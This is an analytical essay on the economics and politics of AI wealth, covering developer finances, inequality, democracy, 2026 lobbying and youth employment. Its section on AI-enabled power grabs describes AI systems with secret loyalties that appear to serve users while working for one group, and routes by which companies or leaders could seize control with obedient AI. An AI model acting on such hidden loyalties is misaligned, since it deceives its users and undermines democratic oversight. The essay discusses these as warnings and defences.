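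Such profits may not last. In the late 1990s, the value of internet and computer firms rose by about $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that a surge in productivity could justify the rise if the firms kept 90 per cent of the gain, but his own estimate made that implausible. Share prices collapsed soon afterwards. Nvidia's customers are also looking for alternatives. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and AMD as well as Nvidia, and its largest contracts are for Google's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

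Data-centre owners have secured revenue by signing long contracts. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within 12 months, The Tech Portal reports. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. SpaceX, a rival, could receive up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic by 2029, although either side can end that contract early. The contracts move the risk of falling AI prices from the data-centre owners to Anthropic, but only while Anthropic can pay. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears that if AI earns less than investors expect, share prices will fall, debts will become harder to repay and promised revenue will never arrive.

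Companies that train models are growing their revenue fast, but profit is scarce. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on running its models for customers and 19 cents on marketing and fees to partners that resell them. Research, training and other costs came to slightly more than the remaining 66 cents, so the company made an operating loss. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter and then lost $567 million in the third. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* puts the company's operating loss for the first nine months at $1.3 billion on revenue of about $33 billion.

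Anthropic cannot stop its research and collect the 66 cents. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out that models less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, so training new ones is more like a running cost than a one-off investment. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* says the company's revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to cover its computing contracts. OpenAI had a similar problem in late 2025, when it forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three quarters of its expected revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. That forecast predates the industry's rapid growth in 2026.

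*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that open-weight models have already destroyed the rents developers hoped to collect, by pushing prices towards the cost of serving one more customer while fixed costs remain enormous. Anthropic's accounts partly support this. The company did not make a profit over the nine months, but the share of revenue left after serving customers rose from 12 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 85 per cent a year later. If Anthropic had charged only the cost of service, almost nothing would have been left. Scarcity is one reason it could charge more, since Anthropic says customers wanted more computing power than it had. It also says it preserved its margins when it cut prices in September. Competition forces Anthropic to pass on savings and keep spending on research, but has not yet forced it to sell at cost.

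In theory, application companies are in the weakest position. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes how each improvement in a general model makes the specialised tools built around earlier models less valuable. A start-up that sells contract-checking software can lose its business when the next Claude or GPT can check contracts on its own. The surplus then goes to the law firm that uses the model, and to that firm's clients if law firms compete on price. It is not yet clear how much surplus there is to pass on. Cabot Wealth judged the customer results in Anthropic's filing impressive in software and life sciences but disappointing elsewhere.

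For now, most of the profits from AI go to the chip designer Nvidia, while developers such as Anthropic spend all they earn and users gain from low prices. Nvidia's shareholders include millions of pension savers, but the richest Americans own most of the listed shares that households hold.

### What could end the competition

A technology with high fixed costs and low running costs favours large sellers. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and serving each customer costs $10 a year. A company with 100 million customers could cover its first year's costs by charging each customer $110. Two companies splitting those customers equally would each need to charge $210, so the first to get ahead could undercut the other and drive it out. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) cites scarce training data and competition for talented staff as further barriers to entry. Several companies can survive if investors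 keep paying for their losses, as they do now, or if the market grows so large that $10 billion is a small cost.

Customers may also improve a product for one another through the data they generate. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* models a developer that uses this data to improve its product, which attracts more customers and generates more data. In this model, if data improves the product strongly enough relative to how quickly old data loses its value, the industry tends towards a natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several), even if nobody breaks competition law.

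Customers can weaken this effect by switching. A company that builds on one developer's model learns how to adapt that model cheaply, but *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the developer finds it harder to keep the customer if that experience carries over to a rival's model. Events in 2026 suggest that many customers can reuse their experience this way. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145 per cent to 45 per cent in the third quarter, and thezvi attributes this partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. *AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that new technologies have displaced many firms that once seemed unassailable, and expects AI to concentrate some industries while opening up others.

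AI that improves AI could make catching up much harder. Suppose a leader is four months ahead, about the lag that Epoch AI estimates for open-weight models, and its newest system doubles the speed of its research. When the follower builds an equally good system four months later, the leader has done what used to be eight months of work. The follower is still four months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled. If the lag stayed at four months, each further doubling of research speed would double the gap again.

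thezvi concludes from Anthropic's filing that its business plan relies on this process, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that AI does not yet have this ability. Even if it comes, a four-month lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to stop others from following. Otherwise customers keep getting powerful AI a few months late.

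Customers would not benefit directly from the leader's best model if the leader stopped selling it. A developer that could earn $1 billion a year by selling access to a system, but $5 billion by using it to design drugs or run its own businesses, would have a good reason not to sell. The drugs could still reach patients, but competition among AI sellers would no longer hold down the price of those drugs. Anthropic used at most 27 per cent of its computing power to serve customers in the first half of 2026, even though demand exceeded supply. Most of the rest went on developing models that it planned to sell, so it was not hoarding, but it can choose between customers and its own projects. At present it needs customers' money to pay for its computing contracts. Competition will be least likely to spread the gains once an AI company no longer needs that money.

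### Is inequality harmless if everyone is rich?

A second reply is that it would hardly matter if a few people owned the machines. Ben Thompson makes this argument in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026), his answer to Trammell and Patel. If AI can do every job, he argues, it can also provide everyone with food, clothing and every service they can imagine. He adds that now is a bad time to discourage investment, because AI needs so much of it.

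He also doubts that work will disappear. About 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 per cent do today, but new jobs replaced the old ones and paid far better. He expects people to still want human lovers, artists and podcasters, and thinks AI-made art will make human art more valuable. Cheap labour might make it affordable again to build things like the cathedrals, which became too expensive once workers were more productive in other jobs.

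Thompson thinks people judge their lives by comparison, so the internet has made many of them less happy by showing them how the rich live. He reads Trammell and Patel as fearing a world in which everyone has enough but some people resent those with more. He finds this one-sided because, if envy survives full automation, the desire for other people's company and work will survive too, and that desire will create jobs.

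His comparison describes human nature fairly but is weaker as economics. People can envy anyone richer than they are, but they can get a job only if a customer has money and wants to spend it on human work. If a few people own nearly everything, they will have most of the money to spend. Meade's butlers and kitchen maids also had jobs because rich people wanted human servants, and Meade considered that the bad outcome.

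Whether abundance makes inequality harmless depends on what people lack, and Thompson's case is strongest for ordinary goods. If machines cut the cost of a comfortable life from $40,000 a year to $400, a tiny tax or a modest gift would keep everyone comfortable. But somebody must provide the $400, because a machine's ability to produce food for everyone does not give everyone a right to it. Machines also use energy, land and minerals, so goods would be cheap rather than free.

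Some goods will stay scarce however productive machines become. Suppose a plot by the sea costs $500,000, or ten years' income for a teacher who earns $50,000 a year. The teacher's income then rises tenfold to $500,000, but the richest bidders' incomes rise a hundredfold and push the price up to $50 million. The plot now costs the teacher 100 years' income. This would matter most in places that many rich people want. Trammell and Patel do not expect such bidding for ordinary houses, so this is a weak reason to fear homelessness.

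Status is scarcer still, because only one person can be first. The economist Fred Hirsch called such goods "positional" in 1976, and economic growth cannot increase their supply. Redistribution helps only if people care about the size of the gap as well as their rank, since even a fairer society would have a richest person. Thompson suggests that distance would solve the problem, because people would not see or think about billionaires in other galaxies.

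Political power also depends on how much people have compared with others, and this inequality can do harm even if nobody is envious. Suppose two sides in a dispute over a tax spend $10 million and $1 million on lobbying and advertising. If AI makes persuasion ten times cheaper, each side can do ten times as much and the richer side keeps its tenfold advantage. If both sides also get richer, but the richer side's budget grows by a factor ten times larger, its advantage becomes a hundredfold. Each citizen still has one vote, and the bigger budget does not always win. But if the owners do win, the law they want applies to everyone, however comfortable people are. Thompson weighs envy against the desire for human company and does not discuss this use of wealth, so his reply does not answer the most serious objection to inequality.

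## Would governments still share the wealth if they no longer needed workers?

Governments could share the gains from AI even if markets did not. Pessimists reply that states introduced schools, pensions and elections partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines filled these roles, rulers would have less reason to share and the public would have less power to make them.

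### Why rulers gave people the vote

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national output in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich minority gave power to people who would tax it because it feared revolution, and the vote was the only promise of redistribution the poor would believe.

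An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. Suppose the average income is 100, and nine people in ten are poor and earn 50 each. Taxes can't go above 40 per cent, because at higher rates people would switch to work the state cannot tax. A 40 per cent tax, shared out equally, would raise a poor person's income to 70. A revolt would destroy part of the economy and leave each poor person with 65.

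The poor can threaten revolt only in some years, for instance when they are well organised. If that happens one year in ten, the rich can pay them not to revolt that year and then stop paying. The poor would then average only 52 a year, so they would do better to revolt while they can. If the rich give them the vote, the poor majority can set the tax every year and get 70, so they have no reason to revolt. If the threat exists nine years in ten, occasional payments average 68, and the rich can keep power without a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the strongest socialist party, responded to the threat with a welfare state.

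If robots could put down any revolt, the rich in this model would offer neither payments nor the vote. But the model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, so it is better at explaining why people won the vote than at predicting whether they would lose it.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the research and doubts that democracy spread mainly because rulers feared revolt. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but needed NATO air support to remove Muammar Gaddafi. Von Knebel gives more weight to war and education. Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars, when governments needed willing soldiers and taxpayers. Industry also needed educated workers, although the benefits of schooling took decades to arrive and were small for any single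 factory owner.

In 2021, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that full automation could reverse these pressures. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would no longer harm the rich, and machines could break up protests. The rich would also have more to fear from elections, because many voters would depend on state payments and want larger ones. Garfinkel noted that democracy was rare for most of the past 5,000 years and has been common for only about two centuries. He thought democracy was more likely than not to decline, though he said nobody can be confident.

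In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that a deliberate choice by the ruling elite may help explain at most about a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened their hold on power. If he is right, many countries became democratic without their rulers deciding that they needed to share power, which suggests that democracy depends less on the value of workers than this argument assumes. But it also means that AI could help future autocrats keep power by helping them avoid such mistakes. Von Knebel expects AI to improve autocrats' decisions, which have often suffered from poor information.

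Needing workers can also be a reason to oppress them. *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020) notes that landowners have historically supported autocracy because they feared higher wages, workers leaving and the loss of their land. It argues that they oppose democracy less when they have less need to control workers. Apartheid South Africa, which restricted where black people could live and work, is an extreme example of that control. The paper's argument suggests that rulers might allow more freedom once machines do the work. But farm labourers replaced by tractors could look for work in towns, whereas full automation would leave no other jobs to look for.

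### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare advanced AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies invest in people because those people bring in money or can threaten their power. A government that depends on income tax gains from good schools, since educated workers earn more and pay more tax, while a government funded by oil needs only enough workers to extract and ship it. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

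Drago and Laine expect AI to have an effect similar to the resource curse because a few companies and states would control it and its revenue would not depend on most people's work. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would gain nothing financially from paying them. A country that taxed AI companies to fund a universal basic income might also fall behind countries that did not. They expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger because oil runs out and still needs some workers, whereas AI could improve indefinitely and also replace soldiers and officials.

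Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently autocrats can use similar wealth. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. Oman spent heavily on public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the wealth, and infant deaths fell only from 263 per 1,000 to 109, still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

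Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the Gulf monarchies' welfare states to credible threats of revolt. Oman's people have benefited, but their case is therefore weak support for optimism about AI. If autocrats share wealth only when they fear their subjects, better surveillance and armed drones could remove their reason to share. Drago and Laine add that rulers who buy off the public can always go back to repressing it.

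Norway did well without such a threat. Its state fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per person. They contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite enormous mineral wealth. They also report that oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue and mining about a third of Congo's. Because the two countries had opposite results with similar shares, the share of revenue that comes from resources is a poor warning sign for AI, though Drago and Laine use it as one. Congo is also a weak test of how governments spend resource income, because it has suffered long wars and about $24 trillion of its minerals are still in the ground.

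The order of events seems to matter more. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for the United States and other countries that hold elections before superintelligence arrives.

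The Norwegian case has two limits. Norwegians still work, and most of their government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so their example shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall, but not that it could survive the end of work. The Norwegian state also controls its oil, while private companies own the leading AI models. A government would have to take its share of the wealth from those companies before it could spend the money well.

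### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument to include the owners. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people make choices as customers and voters, and partly because both need human labour and cooperation. AI could gradually weaken both kinds of influence. If wages fall, households make up a smaller part of demand, and companies have less reason to produce what households want. A government that gets its tax revenue from AI companies and uses AI as officials and police needs less from its citizens. The two changes can reinforce each other, because companies that dominate the economy can press for laws that speed up automation.

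All of this could happen without anyone planning it. Suppose a retailer lets AI choose its suppliers and set its prices, while a rival's managers check every decision. If the checks only slow the rival down, it loses customers until it stops checking. Owners could also lose control this way, while everyone follows their incentives. Hadshar points out that the same forces could instead disempower most people and leave a few in charge, and the fear about private ownership concerns this second outcome.

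*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar drift that starts with competition between countries. Western governments fear China and badly need economic growth, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and copyright. They then pay for part of the development, favour a few leading companies and guard their secrets. The companies and the security services gradually merge into what Carvalho calls "the AI complex". Such companies could punish a country by cutting off its AI, much as a national strike cuts off its labour.

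Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks elites who no longer need skilled workers would lose their incentive to pay for public education or a basic income. Because they could not compete with machines, people might also stop learning difficult skills, which would make them even easier to replace. In the worst case, the economy would shrink instead of booming.

He presents this as an unlikely extreme, and some of it depends on AI staying expensive to develop. He notes that the DeepSeek model released in January 2025 made cheap AI more likely, which would reduce the leading companies' market power. But cheap AI would not make the elite need workers again, so his argument about schools and basic income would not be affected.

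### Seizing power with AI

Power could also change hands suddenly. Today anyone who wants to overthrow a government needs many people to obey, and soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and staff can tell journalists. Large projects need many people too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak. Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but a small group with enough obedient AI might need hardly anyone's help.

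80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* summarises a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It describes three routes:

- The leaders of an AI company could use their own systems to take control, perhaps after governments and businesses have come to depend on them.
- A military commander, or a foreign power, could turn automated forces against the state.
- A head of government could use surveillance and automated policing to disable the opposition and stay in office.

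The most insidious possibility is a secret loyalty, in which an AI system seems to serve its users but works for one person or group. These are warnings about future systems, and how likely they are to come true depends on how much authority governments give to AI and how well they test it first.

A coup breaks the constitution or empties it of meaning, but rich owners can capture a government slowly while elections continue, by funding candidates, supplying its experts and becoming its main source of tax revenue. Hadshar imagines a company called Apex AI, which wins seats on a government council overseeing AI and supplies the council's software. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would benefit Apex, economic models that run on Apex's systems predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex's executives could take over openly but do not need to.

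Coups and political spending by the rich need different defences. 80,000 Hours recommends monitoring how AI companies use their own models, inspecting models for secret loyalties and designing military AI to refuse to take part in coups. None of these measures would stop a billionaire from legally paying for a political campaign. A wealth tax might limit such spending, but it would not prevent a military coup. Hadshar expects each danger to make the other worse, since wealth helps people to seize power and those who hold power can enrich themselves.

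### Could people keep power without working?

Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier under full automation as long as democracy lasts. Today, heavy taxes may lead a surgeon to work less. If machines did the surgery, nobody would need high pay as a reason to train or work hard. Voters may also see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. The political case for sharing would then be stronger, though owners could still respond to taxes by moving capital abroad or saving less.

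Pensions already let people keep an income after employers stop needing them. Carvalho reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30 to 13 per cent between 1967 and 2000, and that researchers attribute the whole fall to Social Security, the public pension. He considers such programmes unaffordable, since the United States has promised $79.5 trillion more over 75 years than it expects to collect, mostly for pensions and healthcare for the old. But he also thinks the political consequences would prevent any government from abolishing them, and retired people have kept their benefits largely because they vote.

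The comparison with pensioners is imperfect. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and retired people paid contributions during their careers. Permanently unemployed people would have neither argument. But unlike pensioners, they would be a majority, and they would be asking for money from a much richer economy.

Trammell and Patel also challenge the idea that power comes only from being useful. People may have power because they can destroy things, even if production does not need them. A disgruntled worker with a dangerous virus could demand money from the rich. Trammell and Patel do not recommend such blackmail, and they point out that it is illegal. They suggest that societies could deliberately keep enough power in many hands to give everyone a say. They compare this to people having to start going to the gym after they stopped doing physical work.

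This reply is the least convincing. The poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model revolt because they would receive part of what survives. Someone who could only cause destruction would gain nothing by carrying out a threat to do so, so the rich might ignore it. The people most willing to cause destruction would also have the most influence, which is a poor basis for a fair settlement. Trammell and Patel accept that a robotic army could make revolutions much easier to suppress. They don't explain which form of disruptive power would be strong enough to influence the rich but safe enough to leave in millions of hands.

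Votes and laws could still make governments share the wealth, because they give people power regardless of what they produce. A court can order a company to pay a tax even if every citizen who benefits is unemployed. But somebody has to enforce the order. If elected officials still control the police and army, votes can keep their power after workers are no longer needed. If the police and army answer to a company or a single leader instead, elections may continue without having any real effect. Owners can also try to influence voters and lawmakers before any order is made, as AI companies already do.

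### What AI money bought in 2026

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on lobbying the American government between July and September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the total at $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Either sum is small for these companies, as Nvidia earns $7.5 million in about 15 minutes at its latest rate of profit.

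Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) notes that AI companies had tried and failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The subjects that Infobae lists from the latest lobbying filings include child safety, export controls, cybersecurity tests and who pays for the electricity that data centres use, but not a tax on AI profits or a public share in the companies.

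Campaign spending was much larger. Two networks funded largely by the technology industry fought over regulation in the November 2026 US congressional midterms. Donors such as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz funded Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules. Public First wants stricter oversight, and half of the $80 million raised by its political committee came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

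Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Public First spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's record looks better than it was because many of its candidates held safe seats. An analysis by The Intercept, cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

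Leading the Future's clearest success came in a June primary in New York. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and he lost despite $15 million in support from Public First. The result also had financial costs. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI staff objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew another $25 million he had planned to give. Meta also took back $25 million of the $65 million it had given to groups active in state races, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026).

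Larger sums did not guarantee victory in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Two thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

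These results are good evidence that owners cannot simply buy an election when voters distrust them. They are weaker evidence that voters rejected AI in particular, since Democrats won across the country and HR NEWS notes that polls did not show AI among voters' main concerns. The election also took place while employers still needed workers, so it can't show what would happen if employers no longer needed them.

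UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (2026) reports that a key dispute between the two networks is whether a single federal system should override state AI laws. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI. Companies and investors with large stakes in AI were therefore paying for much of the argument on both sides, and neither network's main cause was giving the public a share of the profits.

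Money may also be more useful for blocking laws than for winning seats. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation could not pass without 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators are enough to stop it. Taxes and most cash payments can be easier to pass, because the Senate can approve many budget measures by a simple majority. But they still need the support of both chambers and usually the president, so the owners of AI need to win over only one of the three to block them.

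## What has AI done to jobs, pay and inequality so far?

American payroll records through mid-2026 showed no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But firms had begun to hire fewer young people for work that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without AI, so most studies compare occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Software developers and technical writers rank near the top, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom.

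Much of the debate in 2026 was about young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) and *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found large declines in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (*The Broken Ladder*, 2026) think working from home explains the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual unemployment among new graduates.

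| Study | Data | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payrolls of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, to June 2026 | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed jobs | Employment in exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace | The gap is much smaller in a national survey |
| Tucker | US government records of employers and their staff | Workers aged 22–24 in more and less exposed industries, state by state | Employment down 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth | Hiring fell before many firms used AI |
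| Lambert and Schindler | 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts in four countries, 2017–2025 | Occupations more and less suited to AI and to remote work | Remote work predicts fewer junior hires; most of AI's apparent effect disappears | Covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring, up to 2025 |
| Fairlie and Wu | US household survey, to August 2026 | Graduates aged 22–25 against earlier summers, older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment | Unemployment misses graduates who settle for worse jobs |

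### Young workers in exposed jobs

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

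The 19 per cent is therefore a gap between two groups. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed work offset most of the decline in more exposed work. Employment grew in every older age group over the same period, by as much as 11 per cent for people in their late thirties.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had cut hiring rather than dismissing more people. They also used Anthropic's records of Claude use, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do tasks. Where people mostly ask for help, young workers' employment did not fall, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. The economists suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice.

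Their estimate shrinks when they compare occupations with similar proportions of graduates. The most exposed fifth of occupations then falls behind the least exposed fifth by 9 percentage points instead of 18, and the result is only weakly statistically significant. It is reasonable to prefer either estimate. If AI replaces what universities teach, allowing for education hides part of AI's effect. If something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the larger estimate includes harm that AI didn't cause.

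The payroll data come from ADP, which processes wages for employers, and the sample has a higher share of large firms than the economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in this sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. The 19 per cent figure is therefore good evidence about office work at larger firms but weak evidence about young Americans in general.

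Tucker confirms the direction with government records, which do not depend on who ADP's clients are. But the decline in hiring she reports was immediate. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT appeared, only 3.7 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to the research group Employ America. Some employers may have held back on hiring in anticipation of AI, but it is hard to see how so few users could have caused all of the decline so quickly.

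### Remote work as a rival explanation

The occupations that suit AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations on both measures and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Beginners are harder to supervise at a distance and learn more slowly without colleagues nearby, so firms with remote staff have a reason to prefer experienced workers.

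Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work predict similar declines in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work fell only from 1.69 to 1.42 percentage points, while the effect of AI fell from 1.34 to 0.41. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also went on to hire proportionally fewer juniors than similar firms that had not. By 2025, the junior share of new hires for financial analyst roles had fallen by about 5 percentage points relative to carpentry.

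Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test in their payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted the decline, though allowing for remote work lowered their estimate slightly, from 18 points to 15. The two teams may disagree partly because one defines junior workers by age and the other by job level. Employment of young people also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk, which is the best reason to doubt that remote work explains the whole decline.

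The timing gives the sceptics some support. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. But a correction would have stopped once the boom had gone. In the payroll data, these occupations gained 13 points on other occupations by mid-2020, lost that gain by late 2022, and then fell about 17 points further.

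Remote work and AI can also act together, since earlier research suggests firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. The cause matters for policy. Lambert and Schindler think better management could repair the damage from remote work, whereas a decline caused by AI might call for wage subsidies or tax changes.

### The graduates of 2026

Students who graduated in 2026 had been able to use ChatGPT since their first year, and more of their prospective employers used AI than in any earlier summer. Fairlie and Wu therefore examined unemployment among young graduates from June to August, when it is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate was 7.3 per cent, higher than in summer 2025 but within the usual range, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;* ("Is AI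 killing jobs for university graduates?"). It did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees.

Official unemployment leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one recently. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that suit remote work.

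These results conflict less with the payroll data than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop counts as employed, and one who goes back to university leaves the sample. Young people could therefore lose access to well-paid careers without unemployment rising.

Causes other than AI may also have weakened the job market for graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Another possible cause, according to *Money*, is the supply of graduates. Nearly 40 per cent of American workers now have a degree, up from about a quarter in the early 2000s, but only 22 per cent of jobs required one in 2021.

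### Pay has changed less than hiring

If AI made workers easier to replace, their pay should eventually suffer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed jobs. The data exclude bonuses and shares, which make up much of the income in the best-paid exposed occupations.

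Job adverts show a similar pattern. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares adverts before and after September 2025, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software with little supervision. Firms more exposed to such agents had weaker demand for labour afterwards but did not offer lower pay. Employers dislike cutting wages, so they may hire fewer people instead. Average posted pay can also hold steady if the worst-paid vacancies disappear.

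Lambert and Schindler report that Azar, Gine and Sanz-Espín (2025) reached a gloomier result using résumés and job vacancies. Average wages at exposed firms fell by 4.5 per cent, and starting wages for junior posts fell by 6.3 per cent. Those estimates are based on exposure to AI rather than actual use, so remote work could be distorting them too. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) avoided this problem by asking workers whether they used AI and linking the answers to official records. They found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. But Denmark is a small country with strong unions, and the data end before AI agents became common.

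Freelancers have no fixed salary or notice period, so their incomes can change as soon as demand for their work does. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarises a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou of freelancers whose work resembles what text and image generators produce. These freelancers got fewer jobs and earned less after the generators appeared. A record of excellent work did not protect them, and some of the best freelancers may have lost the most.

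### Does AI narrow the gaps between workers?

The newest payroll evidence suggests that AI is widening the gap between beginners and experienced workers, because employers are hiring fewer beginners. Some experiments also found that AI helps stronger performers most. When Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser, those already doing well improved their results by roughly 15 per cent, while those who were struggling did about 8 per cent worse.

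Early studies suggested that AI helps less skilled workers most. In 2023 Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals with degrees. Those with ChatGPT finished 40 per cent faster, and assessors rated their work 18 per cent better. The weakest writers gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly.

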